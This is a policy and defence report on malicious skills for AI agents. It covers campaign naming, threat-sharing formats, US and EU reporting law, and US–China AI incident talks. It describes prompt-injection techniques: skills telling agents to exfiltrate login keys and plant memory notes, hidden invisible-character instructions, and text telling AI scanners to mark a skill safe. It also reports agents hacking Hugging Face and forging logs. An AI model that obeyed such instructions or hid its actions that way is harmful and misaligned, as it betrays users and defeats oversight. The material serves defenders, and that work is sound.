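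The page is useful because it links to a public dataset from a project called Agent Threat Rules. In April, the project scanned 101,280 skills and tool definitions from five registries and flagged 1,434 files, of which 552 came from three accounts. A separate manual review confirmed 751 skills as malicious. The downloadable list of flagged files gives each file's registry, the rule it matched and the severity. Defenders can best use the list to decide what to check first.

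Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), from the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, also published the scanner verdicts for ClawHub's 67,453 skills together with the skills' text, after removing sensitive details. Researchers anywhere can use the data to improve their scanners. But removing details from a skill changes its hash, so a defender can't always match the published copy to the one on a user's computer.

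Private companies can sometimes do more than issue warnings. According to CERT-EU, on 26 May CrowdStrike, Google and the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation took down the servers behind Glassworm, a botnet that had spread through developer tools, npm, PyPI and GitHub. The ClawHavoc server was still running that month.

### One campaign, several names

Antiy CERT kept the name ClawHavoc because Koi had found the campaign first, and translated the name into Chinese. It gave the malicious skill files its own detection name, Trojan/OpenClaw.PolySkill. "Poly" refers to the mix of code, text and settings in a skill.

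ClawHavoc refers to a campaign, a set of attacks that Koi attributed to the same people, while PolySkill is the label that Antiy's antivirus product shows when it detects one of the malicious files. G DATA's *Taming the mess of AV detection names* (2019) distinguishes detection names of this kind from the names of malware families, which cover programs with the same or similar code.

ClawHavoc and PolySkill are not synonyms, so counting PolySkill detections to measure ClawHavoc would include some unrelated skills and miss the infostealer AMOS. Antiy CERT uses PolySkill for "rankaj", a weather skill that Koi left out of ClawHavoc because it worked differently. Antiy CERT has a separate name, Trojan/MacOS.Amos, for AMOS, which most of the campaign's Mac victims would have had.

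The confusion over names also wastes time. An administrator in Shanghai who gets an alert for PolySkill won't find Unit 42's report by searching for that name, because Unit 42 doesn't use it. The administrator also can't tell from the name what to clean up, because Antiy CERT applies it to skills with fake prerequisites, skills that open a backdoor and skills that steal passwords directly. A Thai administrator who read ThaiCERT's February notice might have looked up how to remove NovaStealer when the machine was infected with AMOS.

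Companies also use different names for the trick. Most call it ClickFix, but Antiy CERT calls the version in ClawHavoc "ClickFix 2.0". ESET's *Security in AI agent platforms* uses "AIfix" for a closely related trick, in which attackers put their instructions on a public page hosted by an AI service.

Antivirus companies have struggled for decades to name malware consistently. A committee of researchers proposed common naming rules in 1991, known as the CARO scheme. More than 15 years later, the antivirus researcher Bontchev wrote that it was still the most widely used scheme, but that no product followed it completely.

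In October 2026, VirusTotal published a post on naming in its series about malicious skills. The next post uses names like "Stealer:OpenClaw/Skilldrop2e4c9dbf!sem". The first part gives the type of harm, which in that post is Stealer, Hijacker, Loader or Backdoor. The second part is either OpenClaw or the more general "Agentic". The eight characters after "Skilldrop" usually match the start of the file's hash.

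The characters in a skill's name don't always match its own hash. VirusTotal's example from the four similar skills called "api-helper" has characters from some other hash, probably because related skills share a name taken from one member of the group.

These names are more informative than PolySkill because a defender can see from the name whether a skill steals data or installs a backdoor. They are also hard to remember or pronounce, and they don't identify a campaign, so people will still need names like ClawHavoc. Judging by the history of the CARO naming scheme, other companies will probably adopt only part of this one.

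The companies' lists of hashes are hard to compare, even though hashes should make names less important. Antiy CERT published MD5 hashes, an older kind, while VirusTotal and Unit 42 published SHA-256 hashes. Converting one into the other requires the file or a database that lists both. For its examples of malicious skills, Antiy CERT also gave the hash of a single file, such as SKILL.md, while VirusTotal gave the hash of the whole package, so two defenders could have the same skill and find no hash in common.

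### The formats for sharing

Four standards cover most of what defenders exchange, and each does a different job.

The Traffic Light Protocol labels information by who may see it. RED information is only for its direct recipients, AMBER can also go to their organisation and its clients, GREEN to the wider security community, and CLEAR to anyone. CERT-EU marked its February and May briefs CLEAR, so ThaiCERT or anyone else could have republished them. The labels are a convention between people who trust each other, so they can't prevent a leak.

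STIX is a format for describing threats so that software can read them. It has separate objects for things such as indicators, malware and campaigns, and links between them. An analyst can record that a domain delivers AMOS, and that AMOS is part of ClawHavoc. TAXII is the usual way to deliver STIX records. One organisation puts them on a server, and another's software checks the server for new ones.

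MISP is a free program for storing and exchanging threat intelligence. CIRCL, a CERT in Luxembourg, leads its development, and many other CERTs use it. An analyst creates an entry for an incident, adds hashes, domains and other details, and marks which ones are safe to use for automatic detection. MISP can then copy the entry to partner organisations. It also keeps lists of synonyms, which help analysts see that names like AMOS and Trojan/MacOS.Amos refer to the same malware.

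OSV began as a format for recording flaws in open-source software. Each record gives a package's registry, name and affected versions, so a developer's tools can compare it with what is installed. The Open Source Security Foundation uses the same format for a public list of malicious packages from npm, PyPI and other registries. That list is the closest existing model for a list of malicious skills.

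### A fictional record

Suppose a skill called "receipt-sorter" organises photographs of receipts. It is harmless until version 1.2.0, which adds an instruction for the agent to read a setup page on the publisher's website. From 14 September, that page contains instructions for the agent to send the user's login keys to the website and to save a note in its memory to visit the page every day.

The table shows what a record of this skill might contain. Everything in it is invented, and the domain ends in ".example" because nobody can register such a name.

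| Field | Entry | How well existing formats hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Registry and skill | Example Registry, "receipt-sorter" | Well in OSV, once the registry is on its list |
| Publisher | Account "papertrail-88" | Well in STIX and MISP; OSV has no standard field |
| Versions | 1.2.0 and 1.2.1 are malicious | Well in OSV |
| Hashes | SHA-256 of the package and of each file | Well in STIX and MISP |
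| Fetched domain | setup.receipt-sorter.example, harmful from 14 September | Well in STIX and MISP |
| Instructed behaviour | Send login keys to the website without telling the user; save a note to return daily | Badly: free text only |
| Affected agents | Agent A, version 2.3: obeyed with one language model, refused with another | Badly: no standard field for the result |
| Cleanup | Delete the skill, remove the note from the memory file, replace the login keys | Badly: free text only |
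| Origin | Found by a security company on 16 September and confirmed in a test run | Well in all three |
| Sharing | TLP:CLEAR | Well in STIX and MISP |

No single format holds all the useful fields. OSV is best for identifying who installed the skill, and STIX or MISP is best for identifying which computers contacted the website. A registry could publish an OSV record and link it to a STIX record that holds the remaining fields.

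The origin field, which names the original finder, is easy to fill in. It would have helped in March, when a reader who saw ThaiCERT's second notice, The Hacker News article and CNCERT's alert could have mistaken one warning for three.

### What the record can't hold well

A person who reads a description of the instructed behaviour can recognise the same trick in another skill, but software can't do much with the description because the next attacker will word the instructions differently.

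A detection rule is more precise, but good rules are difficult to write even for ordinary malware. In October, VirusTotal tested a rule for detecting programs that imitate parts of Windows. The first version matched 19 of 43 clean files, so the company removed part of the rule. Rules for English sentences would probably raise more false alarms, and they can also miss obvious attacks. One skill in VirusTotal's collection had invisible characters scattered through a sentence about sending out keys, and a search for the phrase would fail unless the scanner removed them first.

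The field for affected agents is hard to get right because a skill's effect can depend on the language model, as it did in Trend Micro's test of ClawHavoc's fake tool. OSV records are based on the assumption that a malicious version is malicious for everyone who installs it, but a skill's record should give the agent program, the model and the result of each test.

Experience with ordinary malware records helps least with the cleanup field. STIX has an object for recommended actions, but it stores them as text for a person to read. For a skill that changes an agent's memory, that text needs to specify the exact file and line to remove.

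Quoting that line creates a new danger, because many security teams now use language models to read reports, and a model might obey a malicious instruction in a record. Attackers already write text aimed at these models. In the October collection, VirusTotal describes a skill called "agent-hardening", which is advertised as a tool that checks an agent's memory for hidden text. The skill itself contains 888 invisible characters that spell out an instruction to save a new habit to memory. It also contains a visible message telling automated scanners to mark the skill as safe.

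According to OWASP, the list from Agent Threat Rules avoids this by leaving out the text of the attacks. That makes the list safer to share, but it doesn't help someone search a memory file for malicious lines. A record could include a hash of the malicious line, so that software could check each line of the file without showing the words to a model. This would work if a script had written the line, but if the agent wrote the note itself, it may have used its own words, and the hash wouldn't match.

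The most reliable method is to compare an agent's memory files with a copy from before the skill was installed, to see what is new. VirusTotal recommended in February that people monitor these files for changes, as they would with login keys. The comparison doesn't depend on the record's wording, so the record only has to give the date when the skill became harmful and the files it is known to change.

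## Laws and bodies for sharing threat information in the United States and the European Union

In the United States, a company that finds a malicious skill can share the details with legal protection, but it doesn't have to tell anyone. The European Union requires some companies to report security problems within 24 hours, but its lawmakers wrote the rules mostly for flaws and break-ins, and a malicious skill may involve neither. A registry that finds malware installed in many countries could therefore have no clear duty to report it under either system.

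### What the 2015 Act protects

The main American law is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015, not to be confused with CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency). According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, Congress wanted companies to share threat information voluntarily with the government and each other. The Act addresses most of the objections a company's lawyers might raise.

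| Possible objection | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| Someone could sue the company for sharing or receiving the information | Courts must dismiss the case if the company followed the Act |
| Competitors that exchange information could break antitrust law | An exemption covers exchanges and assistance for cybersecurity |
| A rival or journalist could get the information through a public-records request | Government bodies must withhold it |
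| Telling the government could cost the company its legal privilege or trade secrets | Telling the government waives neither |
| A regulator could use the information against the company | Regulators can't use it against lawful activity, though it may inform cybersecurity rules |

The first protection comes from the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) and the rest from neighbouring sections. These protections have conditions. To be protected from lawsuits, a company that reports to the federal government generally has to do so through the Department of Homeland Security, by email, web form or automated feed.

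Under the U.S. Code, the company must also first remove any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. The name of the account that published a malicious skill can therefore stay in the warning, which helps others find more skills from the same attacker. The Congressional Research Service summarises the duty more broadly than the Code does, as removing anything that identifies a person.

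The Act's liability protection covers sharing and receiving information, but not what a company does with it afterwards. If a registry deletes a harmless skill because of a mistaken tip, the Act doesn't stop the skill's author from suing over the deletion. The Act also doesn't require anyone to warn people or act on a tip. skills.sh still listed the fake ponytail skill three days after AIR's report, and the Act didn't require Vercel to remove it.

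### Which malicious skills the Act covers

The Act protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators", which the U.S. Code defines to include much more than file hashes and addresses. The term covers any method of getting a legitimate user to unwittingly defeat a security control, which describes ClawHavoc's fake prerequisites well. It also covers an attacker's command-and-control activity, a description of stolen data, and any other attribute of a threat that the law doesn't forbid disclosing. That last category should include a skill's wording and the notes it leaves in an agent's memory.

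Under the Act, a threat has to endanger the security of a computer system or its data. MoneyRadar, the skill that recommended banks through paid links, probably doesn't qualify, because it didn't break into anything. "let's send it" probably doesn't qualify either if the operator only cheated people who bought the token. Companies that want to warn each other about such dishonest skills can't rely on the Act.

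The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act doesn't specifically address AI, and that some observers want Congress to widen its definitions. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, says the current definitions arguably cover much of what AI requires. He would still add terms for things like distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the answers of another company's model to copy its abilities. Skills that spread infostealers seem to fit the existing definitions.

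The Act is less useful for warnings sent abroad. The U.S. Code excludes foreign powers, which include foreign governments and their agencies, from the recipients the Act covers. An American registry that wrote directly to ThaiCERT, the Thai government's response team, would therefore lack the Act's protection. The warning could still be legal, because the Act doesn't limit otherwise lawful sharing. On a plain reading, the Act would fully protect the registry if it warned a private Thai bank.

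Federal agencies can get around this by publishing indicators, which foreign CERTs can then read. The Act requires the agencies to set up procedures for sharing unclassified indicators with the public where appropriate.

### Short extensions and a dispute in the Senate

Congress passed the Act for ten years and has renewed it only for months at a time since then.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
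| 30 September 2025 | The original term ended |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress renewed the Act until 30 January 2026 |
| Early 2026 | Congress extended it to 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | Congress extended it to 11 December 2026 |
| 8 December 2026 | The House introduced a bill with another short extension |

Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* gives the dates of the first lapse, and DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) gives the December deadline. According to Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026), the latest bill would also fund the government until 19 March 2027. The bill had not passed when Matishak wrote, three days before the Act was due to expire.

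Reports differ on how many times the Act has lapsed. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports two lapses, while Matishak writes that it has lapsed "a handful of times". The second lapse probably came at the end of January.

Few of those involved oppose the Act itself. The main obstacle to renewing it is Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate's homeland security committee. He wants any long renewal to include an amendment that would ban the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. He objects to the past conduct of the FBI and of CISA, the agency that shares its initials with the Act. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the agency with the law.

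Peters has sponsored two bills to renew the Act until 2035. One would also have protected companies retroactively for what they shared during the first lapse. The Trump administration also wants a straightforward renewal. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked for a ten-year extension in the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House version of that bill included the extension, but the Senate version did not.

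The dispute may end in 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Matishak expects Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored one of Peters's bills, to lead the committee.

### Whether the lapses reduced sharing

Many people expected sharing to collapse after the lapse. Baker McKenzie's *CISA Liability Protections Terminate* (2025) repeats a former defence official's prediction that sharing would "almost cease to exist overnight". Six weeks into the lapse, Karpf (2025) wrote that "some estimates" put the fall at 80%, but this is weak evidence because no source or method is given. An opinion piece in CyberScoop (2025) claimed that the lapse had already caused "tangible disruptions".

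People who run sharing programmes saw less change. About a month into the lapse, the CISA official Nick Andersen said sharing was "holding steady", according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025), though he had an obvious interest in sounding reassuring. Daniel, who wants Congress to renew the Act and so had less reason to play down the problem, told Roll Call a year later that he hadn't seen "too much change".

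There are good reasons why sharing might have continued after the law lapsed. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explained that a lapse didn't make sharing illegal, and that anything companies had shared before it kept its protection. The government also kept running its own feed, Automated Indicator Sharing, as Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Law Lapses as Shutdown Begins* (2025) reported it would. The feed sends indicators directly from machine to machine. Most of them come from government agencies, so the feed could still look active even if companies had stopped contributing.

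That arrangement was less certain to last than it seemed, because the department's inspector general had recently found that CISA had no final plan for continuing the feed, according to GovCIO Media's *Shutdown Turns Focus to Cyber Information-Sharing Law*.

The lapses probably harm newcomers more than established companies. Daniel thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. Ari Schwartz, who runs the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, told a conference that sharing groups used to spend months or even years on antitrust and privacy agreements, but mostly needed days after 2015 (Inside Cybersecurity, 2025). An established security company already has such agreements, but a registry that opened this year may still need to negotiate them.

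If the Act's second lapse did begin at the end of January, Koi probably published its ClawHavoc report, and VirusTotal its hashes, while the Act was not in force. This is a small indication that open publication doesn't depend on the Act. Publishing openly also brings companies publicity, which a private exchange between two competitors doesn't.

Daniel also noticed that CISA was sending fewer alerts, which he attributed to shortages of staff and money. Renewing the Act wouldn't fix those shortages.

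### American bodies for AI threats

CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. The agency's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), in which officials and companies plan responses together, wrote it after two exercises in 2024. The playbook explains how companies can voluntarily report attacks and flaws that involve AI systems, and what JCDC will do with the reports. It includes a checklist of details to report, such as the affected system, the indicators and any steps the company has already taken.

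The playbook came out nine months before Anthropic introduced skills, so it has no special procedure for registries. Its checklist would still work for most malicious skills. But the checklist only helps a company that knows JCDC exists and decides to contact it.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about threats to AI among operators of critical infrastructure. The plan gave no date for opening the center.

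The IT-ISAC, the centre for technology companies, argues for using existing centres. This makes sense for most of the malware in skills, because a bank that finds AMOS on a laptop can already get the hashes and addresses from its own sector's centre. A new centre would also need time to recruit members and earn their trust.

The argument is weaker for the parts of a malicious skill that older malware lacks, such as its instructions to the agent. These have to be tested against different agents and language models, and a bank's ISAC may not have the staff for that. Registries may not belong to any centre, particularly if they start as part of a hobby project, as ClawHub did. A specialist team inside the IT-ISAC, open to registries free of charge, might meet both needs more quickly than a separate organisation.

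Companies and officials sometimes need to discuss a problem before anyone has an indicator to share. They used to do this through a council called CIPAC, which was exempt from the public-meeting rules for most federal advisory committees. The Department of Homeland Security abolished CIPAC in March 2025. The advisory council ANCHOR-CI is meant to take over this role for critical infrastructure. Skill registries are not clearly part of critical infrastructure, so the new council's discussions could easily leave them out.

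### What European law requires

Three EU laws could apply to a malicious skill, and each puts the duty on a different kind of company.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer has had to report any flaw in its product that attackers are exploiting, and any severe incident that affects the product's security. The deadlines run from the moment the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem:

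- an early warning within 24 hours
- a fuller notification within 72 hours
- a final report within a month of that notification for an incident, or within 14 days of a fix or workaround for a flaw

The reports go through a single online platform to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to one national CERT, which EU law calls a CSIRT. That CERT must normally pass the report without delay to its counterparts in the EU countries where the product is available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

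The NIS2 directive covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health, banking and cloud computing, along with some smaller ones. They must report significant incidents to their national CERT or another authority. An early warning is due within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month later. An incident is significant if it could seriously disrupt the organisation's services, cost it a lot of money or cause considerable damage to other people. Because NIS2 is a directive, each EU country had to write it into national law, so the details vary.

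The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, reports go to national authorities, normally within 15 days. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. An infostealer that takes a programmer's passwords would rarely meet this standard, and the requirement to report to the AI Office doesn't cover registries because they aren't model developers.

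The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also lets anyone voluntarily report a flaw, an incident or a threat that could affect a product. NIS2 requires governments to allow organisations to exchange indicators and descriptions of attack methods. Under both laws, making a report doesn't by itself increase a company's liability. US law offers similar protection, but the EU laws have no comparable general antitrust exemption.

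Information can leave the EU, but it is shared much less automatically than within the EU. NIS2 permits national CERTs to exchange relevant information with their non-EU counterparts, including personal data if they follow EU privacy law. The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to pass on reports covers only CERTs within the EU. An Austrian CERT can therefore expect relevant reports from its French counterpart, while a Thai CERT receives them only if someone in Europe decides to send them.

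### A malicious skill in twenty countries

Suppose the company behind Example Registry discovers that "receipt-sorter", the invented skill that steals login keys, has users in 20 countries, 12 of them in the EU. The other eight include the United States and Thailand. The table shows who would have to report the skill.

| Who | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A registry that only hosts skills | No duty | Usually no duty, unless NIS2 covers the company and the incident is significant |
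| A company that also makes the agent | No duty | Possibly, under the Cyber Resilience Act: 24 hours |
| An honest publisher whose skill an attacker has altered | No duty | Probably, if the publisher supplies it commercially: 24 hours |
| An organisation whose computers the skill infected | Some critical infrastructure operators | NIS2 organisations, if the incident is significant: 24 hours |
| A security company that finds the skill | No duty | No duty |

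The table leaves out contracts, state laws, the rules of particular industries and privacy law. Under EU privacy law, for example, an organisation that loses personal data usually has 72 hours to tell its data protection authority.

An American registry that only hosts skills may report a malicious one to the Department of Homeland Security, other registries and security companies, but it doesn't have to. The 2015 Act protects this sharing as long as the Act is in force. Congress passed a separate law in 2022 that requires some operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks and ransom payments. Once CISA's detailed rules are in force, these operators will have 72 hours to report an attack. The Congressional Research Service contrasts this one-way reporting after an attack with the 2015 Act's continuous exchange. The 2022 law might apply to a hospital that "receipt-sorter" had infected,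 but probably not to the registry.

Moving the same registry to Ireland would change little. According to the introduction to the Cyber Resilience Act, merely hosting software on an open repository or package manager does not count as putting it on the market. NIS2 covers online marketplaces, but defines them as services through which consumers make contracts with traders or other consumers, so a catalogue of free skills may not qualify.

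The position changes if the company also makes the agent, as with OpenClaw and ClawHub. The agent is then its product, and "receipt-sorter" threatens the people who use it. If the theft counts as a severe incident, the company would have to do the following, even if it was based in California:

1. Send an early warning within 24 hours to ENISA and to one national CERT. For a company with no EU office, the choice of CERT depends on where it has a representative, importer or distributor, or failing that the most users.
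2. List the EU countries where it knows the agent is available, so that the first CERT can alert the others.
3. Tell affected users about the skill and how to remove it.
4. Send the fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month later.

The 12 affected EU countries could therefore hear about the threat within a day or two. The other eight would have no such guarantee, and their CERTs would depend on a European CERT, the company, or a security researcher's blog for the information.

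The duty to inform users could do more good than the reports to governments. The company could meet it by showing a message in the agent itself, without relying on a chain of CERTs, and the message would reach users outside the EU as easily as those inside it. The law also encourages warnings in a format that software can read.

As an exception, a foundation that supports open-source software without selling it can count as an "open-source software steward", which has lighter duties and faces no fines. A steward has to report severe incidents only if they affect the systems it provides for developing the software. It is unclear whether a public registry of skills is such a system, and OpenClaw's foundation may need an answer.

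### Rules for flaws and rules for malware

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw in a product that a threat can exploit. ClawHavoc doesn't fit this definition well, because the attackers didn't need a software flaw. An agent's tendency to act on text from unknown sources could count as a flaw, but nearly every agent has it, and no manufacturer could fix it within the usual reporting cycle.

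Plugin4Shell is much easier to classify, because the missing check was a flaw in each of the four coding agents. AIR disclosed it six days after the reporting duty began. But the companies probably didn't have to report it, because the duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that attackers have used a flaw, and AIR had counted only vulnerable agents.

The definition of a severe incident is more promising because it includes an incident that has led, or could lead, to malicious code running in the product or on a user's systems. Read broadly, this would cover almost any skill that installs an infostealer. But the law's introduction gives the example of an attacker who gets malicious code into a manufacturer's update channel. The hijacking of 20 repositories by TrojanPony's attacker resembles this example, although the repositories' owner would have a duty only if the software was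 a commercial product. A criminal who opens an account and uploads a new skill hasn't broken into anything at the registry, so a company's lawyers could reasonably argue that no incident occurred there.

Lawyers may also disagree about whether text-only skills count as software, because the Act defines software in terms of computer code. The question matters less when the agent's maker has to report, since the agent is certainly software.

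The Commission could settle much of this with guidance saying that an agent's maker must report a malicious skill from its own registry once there is good evidence that it has harmed users. Without the condition about harm, CERTs could receive more reports than they can handle. One report per campaign would be more useful than one per skill, since separate 24-hour warnings for each of ClawHavoc's hundreds of near-identical skills would have helped nobody.

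The rules for flaws also allow secrecy that is poorly suited to malware. A national CERT can delay passing on a report for cybersecurity reasons, for instance when a flaw has no fix and the details would help other attackers. With a malicious skill, the attacker already knows how it works, and users can usually protect themselves as soon as they learn its name. So a CERT should rarely need to withhold the name, even if it limits who sees the skill's exact instructions.

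## Should governments share intelligence on agent malware? The US–China talks and the arguments

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. Their talks have been about models that escape human control and attackers who use AI, and published accounts don't mention malicious skills. Governments still have a good case for sharing the names, hashes and server addresses of malicious skills, because other countries can check this information themselves and it mostly helps defenders. The case for sharing details of unfixed flaws is much weaker.

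### From Beijing to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the Geneva meeting as a mismatch, because the US sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. The talks did not continue after the change of government in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

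Presidents Trump and Xi took up the idea again in Beijing in May 2026. Reuters reported, in a story carried by TechCentral, that the two countries would agree on best practices to stop criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said he didn't think the talks would be happening if China were ahead in AI.

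Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Afterwards, Bessent told reporters that the US had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, adds that the talks left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

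It accepted within the week. After Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the new name, but China's State Council published almost the same text using "AI" instead. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

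Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. The Chinese side wanted to settle this in November. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which Wallstreetcn reposted from a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, lists the open questions: what counts as a major risk, which incidents the two sides must report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if one side fails to report.

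The last question may be the hardest to settle. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When he and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global AI rules, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

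The AI result that Bessent stressed after Shenzhen was that both leaders wanted humans to take part in any major military decision, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave November as the date of the next AI dialogue. It is unclear whether that session took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

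### Attacks by AI and attacks on agents

News reports use "AI cyberattack" for several problems. The May plan was about criminals who use powerful models to break into systems. By September the talks also had to deal with agents that attack without anyone telling them to. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and forged logs to hide it, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*.

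A malicious skill reverses the roles by targeting the agent and its owner. The attacker may not use AI at all. On Macs, ClawHavoc mainly used an infostealer that was already available to rent before OpenClaw existed.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the channel would let each government quickly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). ClawHavoc would not have qualified, because no model had escaped or malfunctioned and the theft of a wallet in Bangkok did not threaten national security.

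A malicious skill could still cause the kind of incident the two governments have in mind. If one took over thousands of agents and used them to attack a bank, the bank might blame a rogue model or a foreign government. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that agreed contacts and procedures would help both sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. It would then be valuable to tell the other side that the agents all had the same skill installed. But a crisis line would be a poor fit for routine reports, such as those about each new batch of fake cryptocurrency tools.

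### The proposal for AI laboratories

In early September Reuters reported that Washington wanted AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information that would help stop AI-linked attacks before they spread. This idea comes closest to sharing threat intelligence, but neither government has officially proposed it. Nikkei reported around the same time that AI-linked attacks were at the top of the American agenda. Both reports cited unnamed people, and a White House official told Reuters that no AI meeting was planned for mid-September.

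Bessent met He on 20 September, so the unnamed sources were roughly right about the meeting. This makes their account of the laboratory proposal more believable but doesn't confirm it. Bessent publicly proposed that governments notify each other. The sentences both governments published after the summit don't mention laboratories, and Lim and Kok describe private-sector involvement as missing.

Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial back-channel between the two countries, has suggested going further and monitoring agents' activity in real time. The Next Web notes that he was speaking for himself, not for the administration.

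Exchanges between laboratories could help against malicious skills, though nobody proposed them for that purpose. When an agent reads a SKILL.md file, it passes the text to its language model. If the model runs on a laboratory's servers, the laboratory receives any malicious instructions in the file. It could notice that thousands of users' agents had suddenly started reading the same instruction to upload login keys, and warn the registry and other laboratories.

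This would require the laboratory to scan its customers' conversations, which many customers would dislike. It also wouldn't work for agents that use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026) points out that the developers of such models can see almost nothing of how people use them.

The laboratories also have reasons to refuse. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by collecting their answers. China called the accusation groundless. An American laboratory is unlikely to send these firms its conversation logs, because the logs contain the answers they are accused of copying. It could send only the text of the malicious skill, which is all another defender would need.

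### The case for sharing

The talks leave open whether governments should exchange intelligence about malware aimed at agents. The argument that they should has four premises:

1. Malicious skills cross borders.
2. No single defender sees the whole attack.
3. Shared intelligence can arrive in time to help.
4. The benefit of sharing is greater than the risk.

Even if all four are true, the argument still needs a reason for governments to be involved. Companies already share a lot of threat intelligence, and they handled most of the response to ClawHavoc without help from diplomats.

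### Registries can delete skills without diplomacy

The first premise is easy to accept, because a skill uploaded to a public registry is available worldwide within minutes. Silverfort's harmless test skill ran in more than 50 cities in six days.

Someone who accepts this could still argue that it makes diplomacy unnecessary. Once a registry deletes a skill, nobody in any country can download it from there, and no treaty could achieve that faster. This is a good argument for people who have not installed the skill yet.

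Removing a malicious skill from a registry doesn't help the people who have already installed it, and it leaves copies elsewhere online, as TrojanPony's hundreds of forks showed. The attacker's server may also keep running. Governments can do things that a registry can't. Police can seize a server in their own country, and a CERT can ask internet providers to warn customers whose machines are contacting it. Companies sometimes carry out takedowns themselves, as with the Glassworm botnet in May, but nobody had taken down ClawHavoc's server by then.

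China would benefit from shared intelligence even though it filters its internet traffic. American delegates warned Chinese officials not to rely on this filtering, and a person familiar with the discussions told Nikkei that China's leaders seemed too confident in their firewall. The Next Web adds that censorship tools have no effect on a swarm of agents. A national filter could be of some use against malicious skills, since it can block a known server for the whole country, but someone first has to supply the server's address.

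### Companies already pool their samples

The white paper from Paris Peace Forum sets out the second premise in detail. It describes three groups of defenders:

- Model developers see what people ask their models to do, but rarely what happens afterwards.
- Network security companies see traffic to command-and-control servers, but not the conversation with the model.
- Companies that protect individual devices see the malware run and the files it touches, but usually can't tell whether AI played a part.

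The white paper is about attackers who use AI. Even if the groups pool all their records on these attacks, they may still not know whether AI made them any better. Malicious skills are easier to trace because the domain in a SKILL.md file will also appear in the network company's logs, and the program it delivers will have a hash on the victim's machine. Defenders can match these records without deciding what role AI played.

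Sharing intelligence on agent malware does not necessarily require governments. VirusTotal and the Cyber Threat Alliance already do much of this work, and the white paper acknowledges that industry groups have long shared threat intelligence.

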